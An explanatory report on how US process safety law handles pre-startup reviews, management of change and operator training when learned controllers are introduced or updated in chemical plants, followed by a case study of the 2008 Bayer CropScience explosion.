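# Pre-startup safety review and operator training when learned controllers are introduced or updated in process plants

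## Startup reviews, operator training and controllers that learn

A pre-startup safety review (PSSR) is the documented check, made before hazardous chemicals enter the equipment, that a new or modified process is ready to run safely. United States process safety law requires the review for certain changes and also requires the plant to train affected operators before the changed process runs. Engineers can usually describe such a change in full, as with a larger pump or a lower temperature limit. A learned controller is harder to describe because its rule for setting valves or setpoints comes from machine learning on plant data or a simulator, no engineer wrote the rule down, and the rule may change whenever someone replaces the controller's parameters.

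### The board operator and the level in a column

Board operators run the process from the control room through the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main computer control system. Rigzone's *What are the duties of a plant operator in oil refining?*, a job description updated in 2025, lists their duties as monitoring and controlling pressures, temperatures, levels and flows, keeping to targets and alarm limits, and carrying out startups and shutdowns. Automatic controllers make most of the valve movements. The operator sets their targets, watches the results and takes over by hand when a controller goes wrong. In the trade press, Control Global's *The Evolution of the Process Control Engineer* describes the operator as the person with the most influence on whether production succeeds or fails.

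One small part of the work is holding the liquid level at the bottom of a distillation column. A column separates a mixture by boiling it. The lighter product leaves at the top as distillate and the heavier product leaves at the bottom, where a heater called the reboiler boils some of the liquid back up the column. King explains in *Practical Process Control Part 10* that the level measures inventory, so a drifting level means that more is entering than leaving, or the reverse. Too much liquid floods the reboiler, and too little exposes its heating tubes. The University of Waterloo's *Bottom Product Transcript* warns that the higher temperatures that follow from exposed tubes are hazardous.

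An exercise in the University of Waterloo's *Piping and Instrumentation Diagram (P&ID)* gives a numerical example. Feed enters at 120 liters an hour, and the column's operating ratios imply that 40 should leave at the top and 80 at the bottom. The bottom flow meter reads 86, so the column is losing 6 liters an hour more than it takes in and the level falls. The suggested causes are the controller's settings or an unstable level sensor.

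Level errors can be fatal, as they were at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, where a lone board operator was restarting one unit while watching others. According to IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, liquid in a splitter tower reached 30 meters, fifteen times the normal level, while the transmitter indicated 2.64 meters and falling. The flammable liquid overfilled a disposal drum and, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), shot out of an open stack. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

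### Feedback, prediction and a learned policy

The ordinary way to hold a level is feedback control. It has three variables, which CEP (2021), a magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), sets out: the setpoint, which is the desired value; the process variable, which is the measured value; and the output, which the controller sends to the valve. The measured value minus the setpoint is the error. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller works out the valve position from the error alone, by a rule that Brandner and Lucia (2025) give in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*. In simplified notation:

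u = u₀ + Kp·e + Ki·Σe·Δt + Kd·ė

Here u is the valve position, u₀ its normal position, e the error, Σe·Δt the error added up over time, and ė how fast the error is changing. The three K's are gains, numbers that an engineer tunes. If the setpoint is 50%, the level reads 54% and Kp is 2, the Kp term opens the bottoms valve by 8 percentage points. If the level stays high, the Ki term keeps opening the valve. In most chemical processes, engineers set Kd to zero. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) reports that over 95% of process control loops use PID controllers.

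A PID loop acts on a single error, but the variables of a column interact. King's example is a column separating propane from butane. More heat at the reboiler purifies the butane at the bottom but, under the most common control scheme, drives butane into the propane at the top. Returning more liquid to the top corrects the propane but upsets the butane again. Model predictive control (MPC) suits this kind of problem. At each step, the computer uses an explicit model of the process to find the sequence of moves that minimizes an objective function over a stated horizon without breaking a stated limit. It makes only the first of those moves, then takes fresh measurements and repeats the search. In Brandner and Lucia's simulations, the horizon was 30 steps of 30 seconds, or 15 minutes. For the column, the limits might read "never below 30%, never above 70%", and anyone can look them up. Engineers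 may fit an MPC model to plant data, but they wrote the rule that turns the model into valve moves.

A learned controller carries out a policy, a mapping from measured plant conditions to control actions such as valve positions, without a written formula or a new search at each step. The policy is often a neural network, whose behavior depends on its fitted parameters. Reinforcement learning sets these parameters by trial and error to increase a reward, usually on a simulator before the controller is used in a plant. For the column, the reward might fall as the level moves away from 50% and drop steeply if the reboiler runs dry. The learning program runs the simulated column, adds up the reward, adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the expected total, and repeats this thousands of times. Brandner and Lucia note that safety limits mostly enter as penalties in the reward. Bloor,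 del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that even the standard method for problems with constraints limits violations only on average over many runs, so any single run may still violate a constraint.

Brandner and Lucia describe a directly learned policy as usually not interpretable, because its current action gives no information about later ones and, unlike MPC, it does not represent limits explicitly. In their simulated polymerization reactor, only 58 of 288 directly learned controllers finished all 50 test batches, and only two of those 58 broke a limit in fewer than 5% of observed states. They also tested a learned policy that chose the setpoints, gains and similar parameters for a conventional operating recipe. It broke no limits in the test batches and finished more than an hour sooner, on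 average, than the hand-tuned recipe. Because the study covered one simulated reactor and the recipe design was the one they were proposing, the failure rate of direct learning there is weak evidence of how it performs elsewhere.

Other engineers also combine learned and classical control. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) feeds parameters discovered by a learning agent to a tuned PID controller. Bloor and colleagues, who see a persistent gap between successes in simulation and use in industry, expect learned policies to succeed mainly by augmenting classical control. "Learned controller" therefore covers both a network that moves the bottoms valve directly and one that only sets the level for a PID loop to hold. Brandner and Lucia regard a policy that only sets recipe numbers as easy to interpret. An operator can read a setpoint on the screen, but the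 reason it is 47% rather than 50% remains inside the network.

### Approval, training, review

Management of change (MOC) is the procedure by which a plant assesses, approves and communicates a change before making it. According to AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change*, its purpose is to keep a change from introducing a new hazard, or raising the risk of an existing one, without anyone knowing. Qualified people, normally independent of the requester, review each request and authorize, amend or reject it. Replacement in kind, such as fitting an identical valve for a worn one, needs no MOC review. Software changes are not automatically exempt. *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes. The guidelines also let operators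 adjust the process within its established limits, so moving a level setpoint from 50% to 55% normally needs no MOC review.

Operators have to be trained before a change takes effect on their shift. OSHA advises that affected employees learn what has changed and how it affects their own tasks. It also recommends practice on a simulated control panel, where an instructor can stage an upset and the operator can bring the process back to normal. Some changes require less, and AIChE allows for simply informing people when that is enough.

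The pre-startup safety review (PSSR) comes last and checks that the other steps are complete. According to the glossary of AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), the review confirms that equipment matches its design specifications, adequate procedures are in place for operation and emergencies, a modified facility has met its management of change (MOC) requirements, and everyone involved in operating the process has completed training. AIChE's *Introduction to Operational Readiness* describes the outcome of such a readiness check as either an authorization to start or a list of remaining work.

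For a new level controller, the request, hazard review and approval come first. Installation and testing follow, while staff rewrite the operating procedures and update the process safety information (PSI), the written record of the process's chemicals, technology, equipment and safe limits. Operators then train on the new arrangement, followed by the pre-startup safety review (PSSR) and startup. The law requires a PSSR of a modified facility only if the change is "significant enough to require a change in the process safety information", as quoted in *Perform A Proper Pre-Startup Safety Review* (Chemical Processing, 2018).

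Startup is a sensible deadline for the review and training because process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operations, according to a CCPS finding cited in the CSB's *Safety Digest*. However, a controller can in principle receive new parameters while the column is running, in which case there is no startup to serve as the deadline.

### What a model update changes

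Suppose the engineers lower Kp from 2 to 1.5. They can tell the shift in one line that the proportional term now moves the valve a quarter less for the same error. An operator who remembers a move of 8 points at a level of 54% can expect 6. A new setpoint or MPC limit is just as easy to announce.

A model update replaces a learned controller's fitted parameters with new ones. One of the network layouts that Brandner and Lucia tried had two inner layers of 50 units each. With ten readings as inputs and three control actions as outputs, such a network has 3,253 parameters, and an update may change any or all of them. No single parameter represents how strongly the valve reacts to a high level. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* that the parameters of a model built from physical principles often have a physical meaning, while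 a data-driven model is a black box that may not hold far beyond the conditions it learned from.

Engineers can give the reason for an update, such as new plant data or a corrected simulator, and report how the new version performed in tests. They can also state the operating envelope, the range of conditions and control actions within which the controller may act, because people set that range outside the network. But they can't give a short, accurate description of the new behavior. OSHA's guidelines call for operating instructions that describe the logic of the control software, because that logic may not otherwise be apparent to the operator. The formula and gains are enough for this in a PID loop, but the only complete statement of a learned policy's logic is the network with all its parameters.

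How much this matters depends on when the change comes. A newly introduced learned controller takes over work that a PID loop, an MPC system or a person did before. The fallback, which is the control arrangement that takes over when someone switches the learned controller off, is also new, and the displays may be too. People are unlikely to overlook a change this large. The plant can start in advisory mode, in which the controller proposes actions and a person decides whether to enter them.

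A discrete update is easier to miss. A new version replaces the old one at a known moment, but the screens look the same and operators still have the habits they formed on the old version. The natural training is a difference briefing, which covers only what has changed between the two versions, but it requires someone who can list the differences. Updates can also be frequent. Bloor and colleagues describe a pH controller for open photobioreactors that first learned from a PID controller's records and was then adjusted daily in service.

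Continuous adaptation means that the controller alters its own parameters as it runs the process, without separate versions that anyone could compare.

### Untold and unknown behavior

The central question is what engineers can usefully tell operators about new controller behavior that the engineers themselves cannot fully describe. Operators may not understand a controller for either of two reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

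Engineers sometimes know about a controller's behavior but haven't told the operators. King describes a likely example. On some columns, the level controller adjusts the reboiler instead of the bottoms valve. When the level is high, the controller adds heat to boil liquid away, but new vapor bubbles in the reboiler push liquid into the column, so the level rises further before it falls. Control engineers call this inverse response. An operator who has never heard of it may think the controller is making matters worse and switch it to manual, which two sentences of instruction would be enough to prevent.

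Other behavior is unknown, in the sense that nobody at the plant or the supplier could describe it. The policy is not random, and an engineer can run the network on any exact set of readings to see what action it would take. But nobody can say in general what it would do across all the sets of readings that haven't been tried. Ten readings with only ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, so tests can only sample them. Conventional control has unknowns too. Brandner and Lucia observe that PID controllers struggle with strongly nonlinear processes and that MPC can deteriorate badly when its model is wrong. With those controllers, however, an engineer can reason from the formula or the model about where trouble is likely to start.

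Better communication can ensure that operators learn what engineers already know about a controller's behavior, but it cannot reveal behavior that no one has discovered. Engineers can still tell operators where their knowledge stops by explaining the operating envelope, the signs that call for the fallback, and the interlocks, which are automatic functions that block an action or shut equipment down when a set condition occurs. Once a test reveals a new behavior, such as an odd response to a falling level, the plant can still fail to tell the night shift about it.

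Operators may not know how a control system will behave because their training left it out, or because its engineers may not know either. The first problem occurred at the Bayer CropScience plant where an explosion killed two workers in 2008. The CSB found that operators had inadequate training on a new DCS, whose workings its engineers could have explained. Pilot training for the Boeing 737 MAX likewise left out a control function that the plane's makers understood. The second problem arises with the learned controllers now in service, especially when they are updated.

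## What United States law requires when a controller is updated

Two federal rules apply when a plant that holds large quantities of hazardous chemicals changes a controller. OSHA's process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, protects workers. The Risk Management Program of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 40 CFR Part 68, protects people and the environment outside the plant. Congress called for both in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, according to the preamble to OSHA's final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992).

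The duties in that rule that matter for a controller are in paragraphs (f) on operating procedures, (g) on training, (i) on the PSSR and (l) on MOC. The table lists the last three with their EPA counterparts.

| Duty | OSHA | EPA | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the change | (l)(2) | 68.75 | Any change except replacement in kind | Before the change |
| Inform and train affected employees | (l)(3) | 68.75 | Any change except replacement in kind | Before startup of the process or the affected part |
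| Update the PSI | (l)(4) | 68.75 | A change that alters the PSI | None stated |
| Update the operating procedures | (l)(5) | 68.75 | A change that alters the procedures | None stated |
| Carry out a PSSR | (i) | 68.77 | A new facility, or a modification that needs a change in the PSI | Before hazardous chemicals enter the process |
| Give initial operator training | (g)(1) | 68.71 | Assignment to a process | Before the employee operates it |
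| Give refresher training | (g)(2) | 68.71 | Passage of time | At least every three years |

EPA's section 68.77 follows OSHA's paragraph (i) almost word for word, but replaces "facilities" with "stationary sources" and "highly hazardous chemicals" with "regulated substances". Arguments about when OSHA requires a PSSR therefore largely apply to EPA's program too.

### Whether a model update is a change

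Paragraph (l) applies when a plant changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, or alters a facility in a way that affects a process under the rule. OSHA's guidelines list computer program revisions among equipment changes, which suggests that new controller parameters count as a change even if only the numbers in a file differ. OSHA's current directive for its inspectors, which Alaska adopted in the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *AKOSH Program Directive No. 24-04* (2024), also supports this reading. In it, OSHA answers a question about maintenance duties for a vessel with a level controller, two high-level alarms and an interlock that stops the supply pump. OSHA says the rule covers control systems that can affect the process, along with the alarms and interlocks. The answer is not a ruling on updates, but it makes it hard to argue that a level controller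 is outside the rule.

The exemption for replacement in kind would apply only if the updated controller met the design specification of the old one, and a useful specification would have to cover how the controller responds.

Once paragraph (l) applies, the plant must consider the effect on safety and health before it makes the change. It need not repeat its process hazard analysis (PHA), the formal study of what could go wrong in the process and what would result. The PHA is due at least every five years, and OSHA (2019) wrote in a letter that even a long shutdown does not extend the interval. In an earlier letter, OSHA (1996) wrote that a plant may need to redo the study sooner if it modifies a facility "more than slightly". A controller updated every month would go through 60 versions in five years. When OSHA chose the five-year interval, it agreed with commenters that MOC and the PSSR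 would keep the process safe between studies. That argument is weaker for a change that goes through MOC alone.

### Training without a pre-startup review

Some commenters on OSHA's 1990 proposal objected to requiring a PSSR for every modified facility, however minor the modification. OSHA replied in the preamble that it had not intended to cover slight modifications, and it clarified the wording. When a Chevron employee later asked how far a plant could change before it counted as new, OSHA confirmed that a modification too small to require a change in the PSI still has to go through MOC. MOC includes the duty to inform and train employees, so a plant may have to train its operators on a model update even when the update doesn't require a PSSR.

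OSHA expects the PSI to include flow diagrams, piping and instrument diagrams, maximum inventories, the limits beyond which conditions count as an upset, and an estimate of what happens beyond those limits. A new version of the distillation column's level controller changes none of this information if it keeps the same instruments, valve and limits of 30% and 70%, and differs only in how it moves the valve while the level is between those limits. If the new version also reads an additional flow meter, or comes with a wider operating envelope that the plant has recorded in its PSI, the PSI changes and the plant must carry out a PSSR.

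The inspectors' directive from the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development gives a spare pump piped in parallel with an existing one as an example of a modification that needs a PSSR. The spare may do the same job as the first pump, but its new piping has to go on the diagram. A model update could alter every valve movement in normal operation without changing the diagram. Because the test relies on drawings, it works well for hardware but poorly for updates that change only how a controller behaves.

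The directive also lets plants choose whether to include loop diagrams, flow charts and narrative descriptions of control systems in the PSI. A plant that files a description of how its learned controller responds must revise it when the response changes, and will then find it hard to deny that a PSSR is due. This is a poor incentive, because a plant can avoid the extra review work by filing less.

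The word "facility" could widen the gap further. The PSSR applies only to new and modified facilities, whereas paragraph (l) also names technology, equipment and procedures. The rule defines a facility as the buildings, containers or equipment that contain a process, so a plant could argue that controller software is not part of one. However, Congress had told OSHA to require pre-startup reviews of "all newly installed or modified equipment". The statute is a good reason to read "facility" broadly, but it cannot remove the rule's explicit condition about the PSI.

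When a modification requires a pre-startup safety review, the reviewers must confirm, among other things, that equipment matches its design specifications. For a model update, they can check that the installed file is the one engineers tested and that the limits around it are the ones the plant approved. They cannot check all of the policy's behavior this way, because nobody has written a specification that detailed.

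Under *CA Lab Code Section 7863*, California's pre-startup safety reviews "shall include knowledgeable operating employees". Paragraph (c) of the federal OSHA rule requires employers to consult employees on hazard analyses and on developing the other elements of process safety management, but employers can do this without including an operator in each pre-startup review. When a learned controller is updated, a board operator on the review could ask what the screen will show when the new version does something unfamiliar, and could point out which habits from the old version are likely to mislead operators. However, California's review requirement also depends on a change in the process safety information, so an update that doesn't change that information doesn't trigger the requirement to include an operator.

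### Limits stay, steps may not

Paragraph (f) requires written procedures for each phase of operation, from initial startup to emergency shutdown. They must set out the operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them, the steps to avoid or correct a deviation, and the safety systems and what they do.

A model update does not change the column's level limits or the consequences of going outside them, but it may change the steps the operator should take. Suppose the procedure requires the operator to switch to manual if the bottoms valve has not begun to open by the time the level reaches 60%, because the old version always opened it before then. The new version does not open the valve until 63%. Operators who follow the procedure will now take over from a controller that is working normally. After a few unnecessary takeovers, they may start to wait, and then wait too long when the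 controller does fail.

Paragraph (l)(5) requires the plant to rewrite that step, but someone first has to notice the move from 60% to 63%, and nothing in the written procedure shows engineers that it is out of date. OSHA added a yearly check that operating procedures are current and accurate. A controller updated monthly could go through a dozen versions between checks, so the plant would have to compare the procedure with the controller at every update.

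Under the directive, simplified loop diagrams, flow charts and narratives cannot replace written operating procedures, although plants may add them. Requiring written procedures helps with learned controllers, because a plant can write down limits and steps even if it cannot describe the controller's learned policy. Only OSHA's nonmandatory guidelines also call for the software's logic.

### An update with no startup

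Paragraph (i)(2) requires the PSSR before hazardous chemicals are introduced, and under paragraph (l)(3) employees must be "informed of, and trained in, the change prior to start-up". But engineers may be able to load new parameters while the column is running, with the chemicals already inside and no restart.

On a narrow reading, neither deadline applies to an update of this kind, because it involves no startup. The plant could load the new version on Monday and brief the operators on Friday. The rule's history gives this reading some support. OSHA's 1990 proposal called for training as early as practicable before "implementation" of the change. Commenters asked for "start-up" instead, and OSHA agreed, explaining that the training had to be complete before startup "and not necessarily before implementation of the change".

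If the deadline is read in light of its purpose, putting a new version in control of the valve can count as startup of "the affected part of the process" under paragraph (l)(3). The change of wording makes most sense for a unit that is out of service. A new pump may be installed weeks before anyone runs it, which gives operators time to train. An update loaded into a running plant leaves no such interval, because the new policy acts on the valve at once. OSHA imposed the duty because it feared that people unaware of a change might cause an incident by doing their jobs as they had in the past, and that reason applies in full to such an update.

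OSHA's guidelines support the purposive reading. OSHA advises that operating personnel learn about changes in procedures "before the change is made". If the plant shuts down the process to make the change, the procedures must also be updated before startup. Because OSHA treats shutdowns as a separate case, its advice therefore also covers changes made while the process is running, and operators should be briefed before those changes. However, the guidelines are not mandatory, and this advice covers only changes in procedures, which not every controller update involves.

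The purposive reading is stronger, because the narrow reading would protect operators least when they have the least time to adjust. The duty in paragraph (l)(2) does not depend on a startup, so a plant that prefers the narrow reading must still assess the change in advance. If that assessment considered operators who had not heard of the new version, it would probably show that they should be told before the change.

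When an update does alter the PSI, the PSSR rule, read literally, would require the plant to empty the unit, review the change and start again. Replacing a file would then add a startup, the phase in which incidents are most frequent. Amoco and other companies made a similar argument in the rulemaking against having to correct every equipment deficiency "before further use". OSHA accepted it, and plants may correct such deficiencies in a safe and timely manner if they take the necessary steps to operate safely in the meantime. Completing the PSSR before the new version takes control, with the column still running, would be consistent with that decision.

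The official texts closest to the question do not settle it. The preamble explains the choice of "start-up" without mentioning changes to a running unit. The 1996 letter and most of the directive's six answers on the PSSR are about pumps and tanks. SAFTENG's *OSHA clarifies some PSM standard terms* (2024) reports that early in 2024 OSHA posted a letter clarifying several terms, including "initial startup", a phrase from paragraph (f). But OSHA stated in the letter that its clarifications are not official definitions and that new definitions would require rulemaking.

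OSHA described its own revision of the standard at that time as being in the pre-rule stage. EPA has since published a proposal. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), which appeared on February 24, would amend the agency's 2024 changes to the Risk Management Program, including provisions on safer technology, third-party audits, employee participation and power loss. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's note from August, still describes the rule as a proposal. According to the note, the proposal covers 14 issues and reflects EPA's aim of reducing regulatory burdens and bringing the program closer to OSHA's standard. A proposal with that aim is unlikely to add a new duty on software updates, but plants will need to check the final wording of sections 68.71, 68.75 and 68.77.

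### "Trained in the change"

The rule does not specify how long training must last or what method it must use. Two unions, the United Steelworkers and the International Chemical Workers Union, had asked for at least 40 hours of initial training for workers whose jobs could affect an imminent danger, and 80 hours for the managers and supervisors directly responsible. A witness from the Laborers' National Health and Safety Fund called the proposal seriously deficient because it did not address the form, content or duration of training. Most participants wanted employers to decide because they thought processes and people differ too much for one figure, and OSHA agreed. That dispute was about initial and refresher training, but paragraph (l)(3) also sets no duration or method. A plant therefore decides how much training a model update needs, and the wording does not rule out a few minutes at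 shift handover.

According to OSHA's preamble, employees must learn how the change will affect their job tasks. This does not require an explanation of the controller, so employers can meet the duty even when the controller is a neural network. The board operator's tasks are to watch the level, judge whether the controller is working adequately, and take over if it is not. Training in the change means preparing the operator to do those things with the new version in control.

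Updating a controller affects operators' tasks even if the screens look the same, because operators must judge whether it is controlling the process adequately, and to do that they need to know how it normally behaves. Paragraph (l)(3) therefore requires the plant to train them in the change. It is unclear whether the words "whose job tasks will be affected" apply to operators or only to maintenance and contract employees, but operators need training under either reading.

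The plant's duty is less clear when it does not know how the update will affect those tasks. Requiring training on every effect would bar plants from running any learned controller whose behavior their engineers had not fully mapped, and nothing in the rule or the preamble suggests such a ban. But if training had to cover only known effects, a plant could shorten its briefing by testing less. The duty to assess the change partly prevents this, because a plant that must consider the impact on safety before the change cannot fairly treat as unknowable something that a reasonable test would have shown. Operators can be "informed of" whatever remains unknown after a serious assessment.

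Paragraph (l)(3) requires a plant to inform operators of a change and to train them in it. If the plant has not tested the new version with, say, the feed below half its normal rate, it can inform operators of that. It cannot train them in what the controller will do at such low feed, but it can train them to watch the level more closely then and to switch to the fallback.

### What counts as understood

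The rule requires proof of understanding for only some training. Under paragraph (g)(3), the employer must keep a record showing that everyone who operates a process took and understood the training "required by this paragraph", meaning the initial and refresher training covered by paragraph (g). The record must identify the employee, the date and how the employer verified understanding. Training in a change comes under paragraph (l)(3), which has no such requirement. The proposed rule had mentioned "supplemental training" in paragraph (g), but OSHA removed the term because it saw little difference from refresher training. On the wording alone, then, a plant could brief its operators on an update and keep no record of whether they understood it.

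Under OSHA's guidelines, affected employees should understand how a change affects their tasks. When a pre-startup safety review is required, the reviewers must confirm that operator training is complete. Refresher training every three years is not enough for a controller that changes every month. Employers must consult operators when setting the refresher interval, and under the directive, departures from operating procedures or apparent gaps in training can justify shortening it.

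The employer has to determine that employees have understood the training they received and can follow the current procedures, but OSHA does not prescribe a test. The directive from the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development allows a written test, a demonstration on the job or another method, as long as the employer documents it. Understanding here means understanding what the course covered, so an operator can answer every question correctly after a briefing that omitted the most important change, and the record will look the same as that of a colleague who had a complete briefing.

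After a model update, an instructor can still ask what the operator should do, but a question about how far the controller moves the valve may have no single answer. When the PID controller's proportional gain changed in the earlier example, an instructor could ask how far that term moves the valve at a level of 54% and expect the answer "6 points". With a learned controller, the valve's movement also depends on the controller's other readings. OSHA recommends that employers write measurable training goals beforehand, stating what the employee will do to show competence, under what conditions, and what counts as acceptable performance. For the column, a goal could be that an operator who sees the level at 66% and rising on a simulator, with the new version in control, switches to the fallback before the level reaches 70%. An operator can learn to do that even if nobody can explain why the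 controller let the level rise.

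## The 2008 Bayer CropScience explosion after a control system change

During a long outage at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, Bayer CropScience replaced the distributed control system (DCS) and one of the vessels in the unit that made methomyl, an insecticide also used to make another, Larvin. Before the unit restarted in August 2008, staff filled in a pre-startup checklist, and operators had some time to practice on the new control screens. On the night of August 28, during this first restart, the new vessel exploded. Two operators died, and the county told more than 40,000 people to stay indoors for over three hours. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final investigation report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

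### The residue treater

The vessel that exploded was a residue treater, which handled waste. Upstream, the unit made methomyl dissolved in a solvent, methyl isobutyl ketone (MIBK), then added hexane to crystallize the methomyl. Centrifuges separated the crystals, and distillation recovered most of the solvent. The leftover liquid, which normally contained up to about 22% methomyl, went to the residue treater, where the methomyl broke down in hot solvent until less than 0.5% remained. The plant then burned the liquid as boiler fuel.

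Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down, and it breaks down faster when it is hotter or more concentrated. The startup procedure therefore required operators to fill the 4,500-gallon vessel to about 30% with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135 °C before adding any waste. The incoming methomyl would then be dilute and would decompose at once instead of building up. Three interlocks held the feed valve shut until the temperature was high enough, the pressure was low enough and the liquid was circulating.

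In the August restart, the crew skipped the solvent. At about 4 a.m. on August 28, a board operator opened the feed valve by hand, and waste began running into a nearly empty, unheated vessel at about 1.5 gallons a minute. Just after 6 p.m., with the vessel about 30% full, the crew started the circulation pump. The temperature soon began to climb because the waste was generating heat. A steam valve was shut and the heater was cold, but the rise looked much like what the board operator expected from the heater.

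At about 10:25 p.m., a high-pressure alarm sounded. The board operator suspected a blocked vent, a familiar problem on that vessel, and sent two outside operators to look. They were close to the vessel when it burst eight minutes later. The CSB's *In Preliminary Findings, CSB Investigators Report Bayer CropScience Explosion Was Caused by Runaway Chemical Reaction* (2009) put the methomyl concentration in the vessel at up to 20%, and the final report raised the estimate to at least 40%. Engineers had sized the pressure relief system for a concentration of less than 2%.

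### A checklist answered "yes"

Bayer recorded the PSSR of the new vessel on an eight-page checklist, with boxes for "yes", "no" and "not applicable". A further PSSR covered the control system. Staff told CSB investigators that operators and other specialists had no direct part in this limited work. Board operators had helped to design the new screens and could have told reviewers that some of the screens they had asked for were not ready. More than one of them also believed that the vessel's heater could not reach the required temperature.

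The reviewers answered "yes" to a checklist item on whether operating procedures adequately covered the change, although nobody had revised the procedures for the new control system. Operators were using an unsigned draft, with a watermark dated November 2007, that was essentially the same as the approved version. About 400 of its more than 1,000 pages explained how to start, run and shut down the unit, and they described the old Honeywell control system. Many operators told investigators that they didn't rely on the procedures because they felt they already knew how to run the unit. A reviewer could have discovered the error in minutes by asking an operator to find the written steps for starting the residue treater from the new screens.

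The reviewers also marked incomplete equipment checks as complete. During the startup, staff discovered that a valve was missing from a line meant to drip small amounts of MIBK into instruments and piping, so the solvent flowed in continuously. A broken cooling-water valve on a condenser added to the excess of MIBK. The CSB found that both faults directly contributed to the high methomyl concentration. It also found that project engineers had not verified critical control and indication circuits in the new DCS, and that the unit's toxic gas monitor was out of service.

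Reviewers answered some items correctly, including "no" when asked whether the plant had arranged adequate technical coverage for the startup. They named two people to deal with the problem but set no due date, so the startup could go ahead with the item still open, and it did. The technical advisor assigned to methomyl had never worked on that unit, and no technical advisor was on duty at night, when the pressure began to rise.

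The CSB has described this review in several ways. In the body of its final report, it concludes that Bayer did not conduct an adequate PSSR. In the report's list of causes, it states that Bayer "did not apply standard PSSR and turnover practices" to the control system project, and the CSB's *Safety Digest* repeats that wording. The press release, *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), says the startup began before a PSSR was complete. Someone who read only the list of causes, the digest or the press release could conclude that Bayer skipped the review or knowingly left it half done.

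The accounts are consistent if the paperwork is considered separately from the checks it was supposed to confirm. Bayer carried out a review, and its staff treated it as complete. However, they did not follow the standard practice of having people from several disciplines check the installation in the field, and much of the equipment was not ready when the startup began. "Inadequate" is therefore the most accurate description of the review. Bayer already had a PSSR requirement and a form, so a rule requiring a completed checklist for every change would not have stopped this startup.

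### Two changeovers to the same system

Bayer moved the Larvin unit to a Siemens DCS in 2007 and the methomyl unit in 2008. Operators ran both units from the same control room. The CSB refers to "Larvin" and "methomyl" board operators, but operators were qualified on both units. Because they were not two separate groups, the useful comparison is between the two ways Bayer introduced the system.

Before the Larvin startup, board operators attended four formal training sessions led by a Bayer process engineer and a contractor from the company that had configured the system. They learned to control valves and pumps on a simulated operating station, and they had help during and after the startup. The CSB criticized the manual they received because its contents did not match the steps operators had to take. According to the CSB, the operators were proficient with the Larvin system by spring 2008.

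Management decided that comprehensive formal training was unnecessary for methomyl. It assumed that operators had learned the system from many hours on Larvin, and that those who had helped design the methomyl screens were already familiar enough with them. Operators got minimal instruction on a few specific processes and otherwise taught themselves during their shifts, as time allowed. Management offered optional time at the new console, so each operator decided how much to practice.

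The assumption was partly right, because operators who had run Larvin on the Siemens system knew how to select a device, open a valve and read an alarm. But methomyl was much harder to control, and operators could not learn from running Larvin which numbers to enter for a different process.

Some of those numbers had changed. The old system showed one vessel's level as "percent full", while the new one showed the total quantity inside, which the CSB gives as pounds in one passage and gallons in another. A half-full 4,500-gallon vessel, for example, would have read 50% on the old system and 2,250 gallons on the new one. Operators taped paper conversion sheets to the console, but some sheets had not yet been made on the night of the explosion. The new system also showed the ratio of the two solvents as a different number. One operator told investigators that "when we first started this process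 we were pretty much guessing", and that nobody had told them what amounts to use in the new system.

Entering commands was also slower. On the old keyboard system, which resembled a spreadsheet, operators could change several variables at once. With the Siemens system, they had to select each device with a mouse and change one variable at a time. The CSB accepted that this made data entry clearer, but operators had to move among several screens for tasks such as starting a reaction or tracing an alarm. Some equipment took up at least three of the five process displays. The operators had asked for overview screens showing several pieces of equipment together, but the project engineers had not supplied them in time for the startup. The *Safety Digest* now advises plants to include a process overview in computerized controls and to consider simulators for training operators in abnormal startups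 and shutdowns.

The comparison shows that Bayer knew how to prepare operators for this system, since it had done so for Larvin a year before, but chose to do much less for the harder methomyl process. Larvin-style training still may not have made the methomyl startup safe, because methomyl had more difficult chemistry and a run of broken equipment. Many staff were also working 60 to 70 hours a week before the startup, although the CSB could not determine whether fatigue affected their decisions. Training was among the subjects of the OSHA citations that Bayer settled for $143,000, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer to Pay $143K Fine Over 2008 West Virginia Plant Explosion* (2010). The U.S. Department of Justice later described a government complaint that employees were not fully trained to understand or operate the system.

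The CSB recommended an independent study of the control rooms at Institute, covering the screens, fatigue, and operators' familiarity with the controls. It reported in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) that Bayer had commissioned the study and said it had resolved every recommendation. The CSB closed the matter as acceptable.

### Weighing the causes

The runaway had two direct causes. The crew fed concentrated waste into a vessel with no hot solvent in it, and the interlocks that should have prevented this had been bypassed. Staff acknowledged that they had not done the solvent run but could not say who had decided to go ahead without it.

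Operators bypassed the temperature interlock out of an old habit. Board operators said the heater reached only about 130 °C, five degrees short of the setting that would release the feed valve, so some had learned to bypass the interlock and open the valve 5 to 10 degrees early, letting heat from the methomyl raise the temperature the rest of the way. This had worked when the vessel already held plenty of hot solvent. On August 28, the liquid was only 60 to 65 °C when circulation began, and most of it was waste.

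Board operators were not supposed to have the password for this bypass, but supervisors commonly left themselves logged in during startups. How much management knew is unclear. The CSB's final report describes managers as too remote from operations to know about the bypassing, but in the 2011 press release the CSB's investigations manager said it had gone on with managers' knowledge. Investigators had already recommended revising the procedures for bypassing interlocks during startup after a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner.

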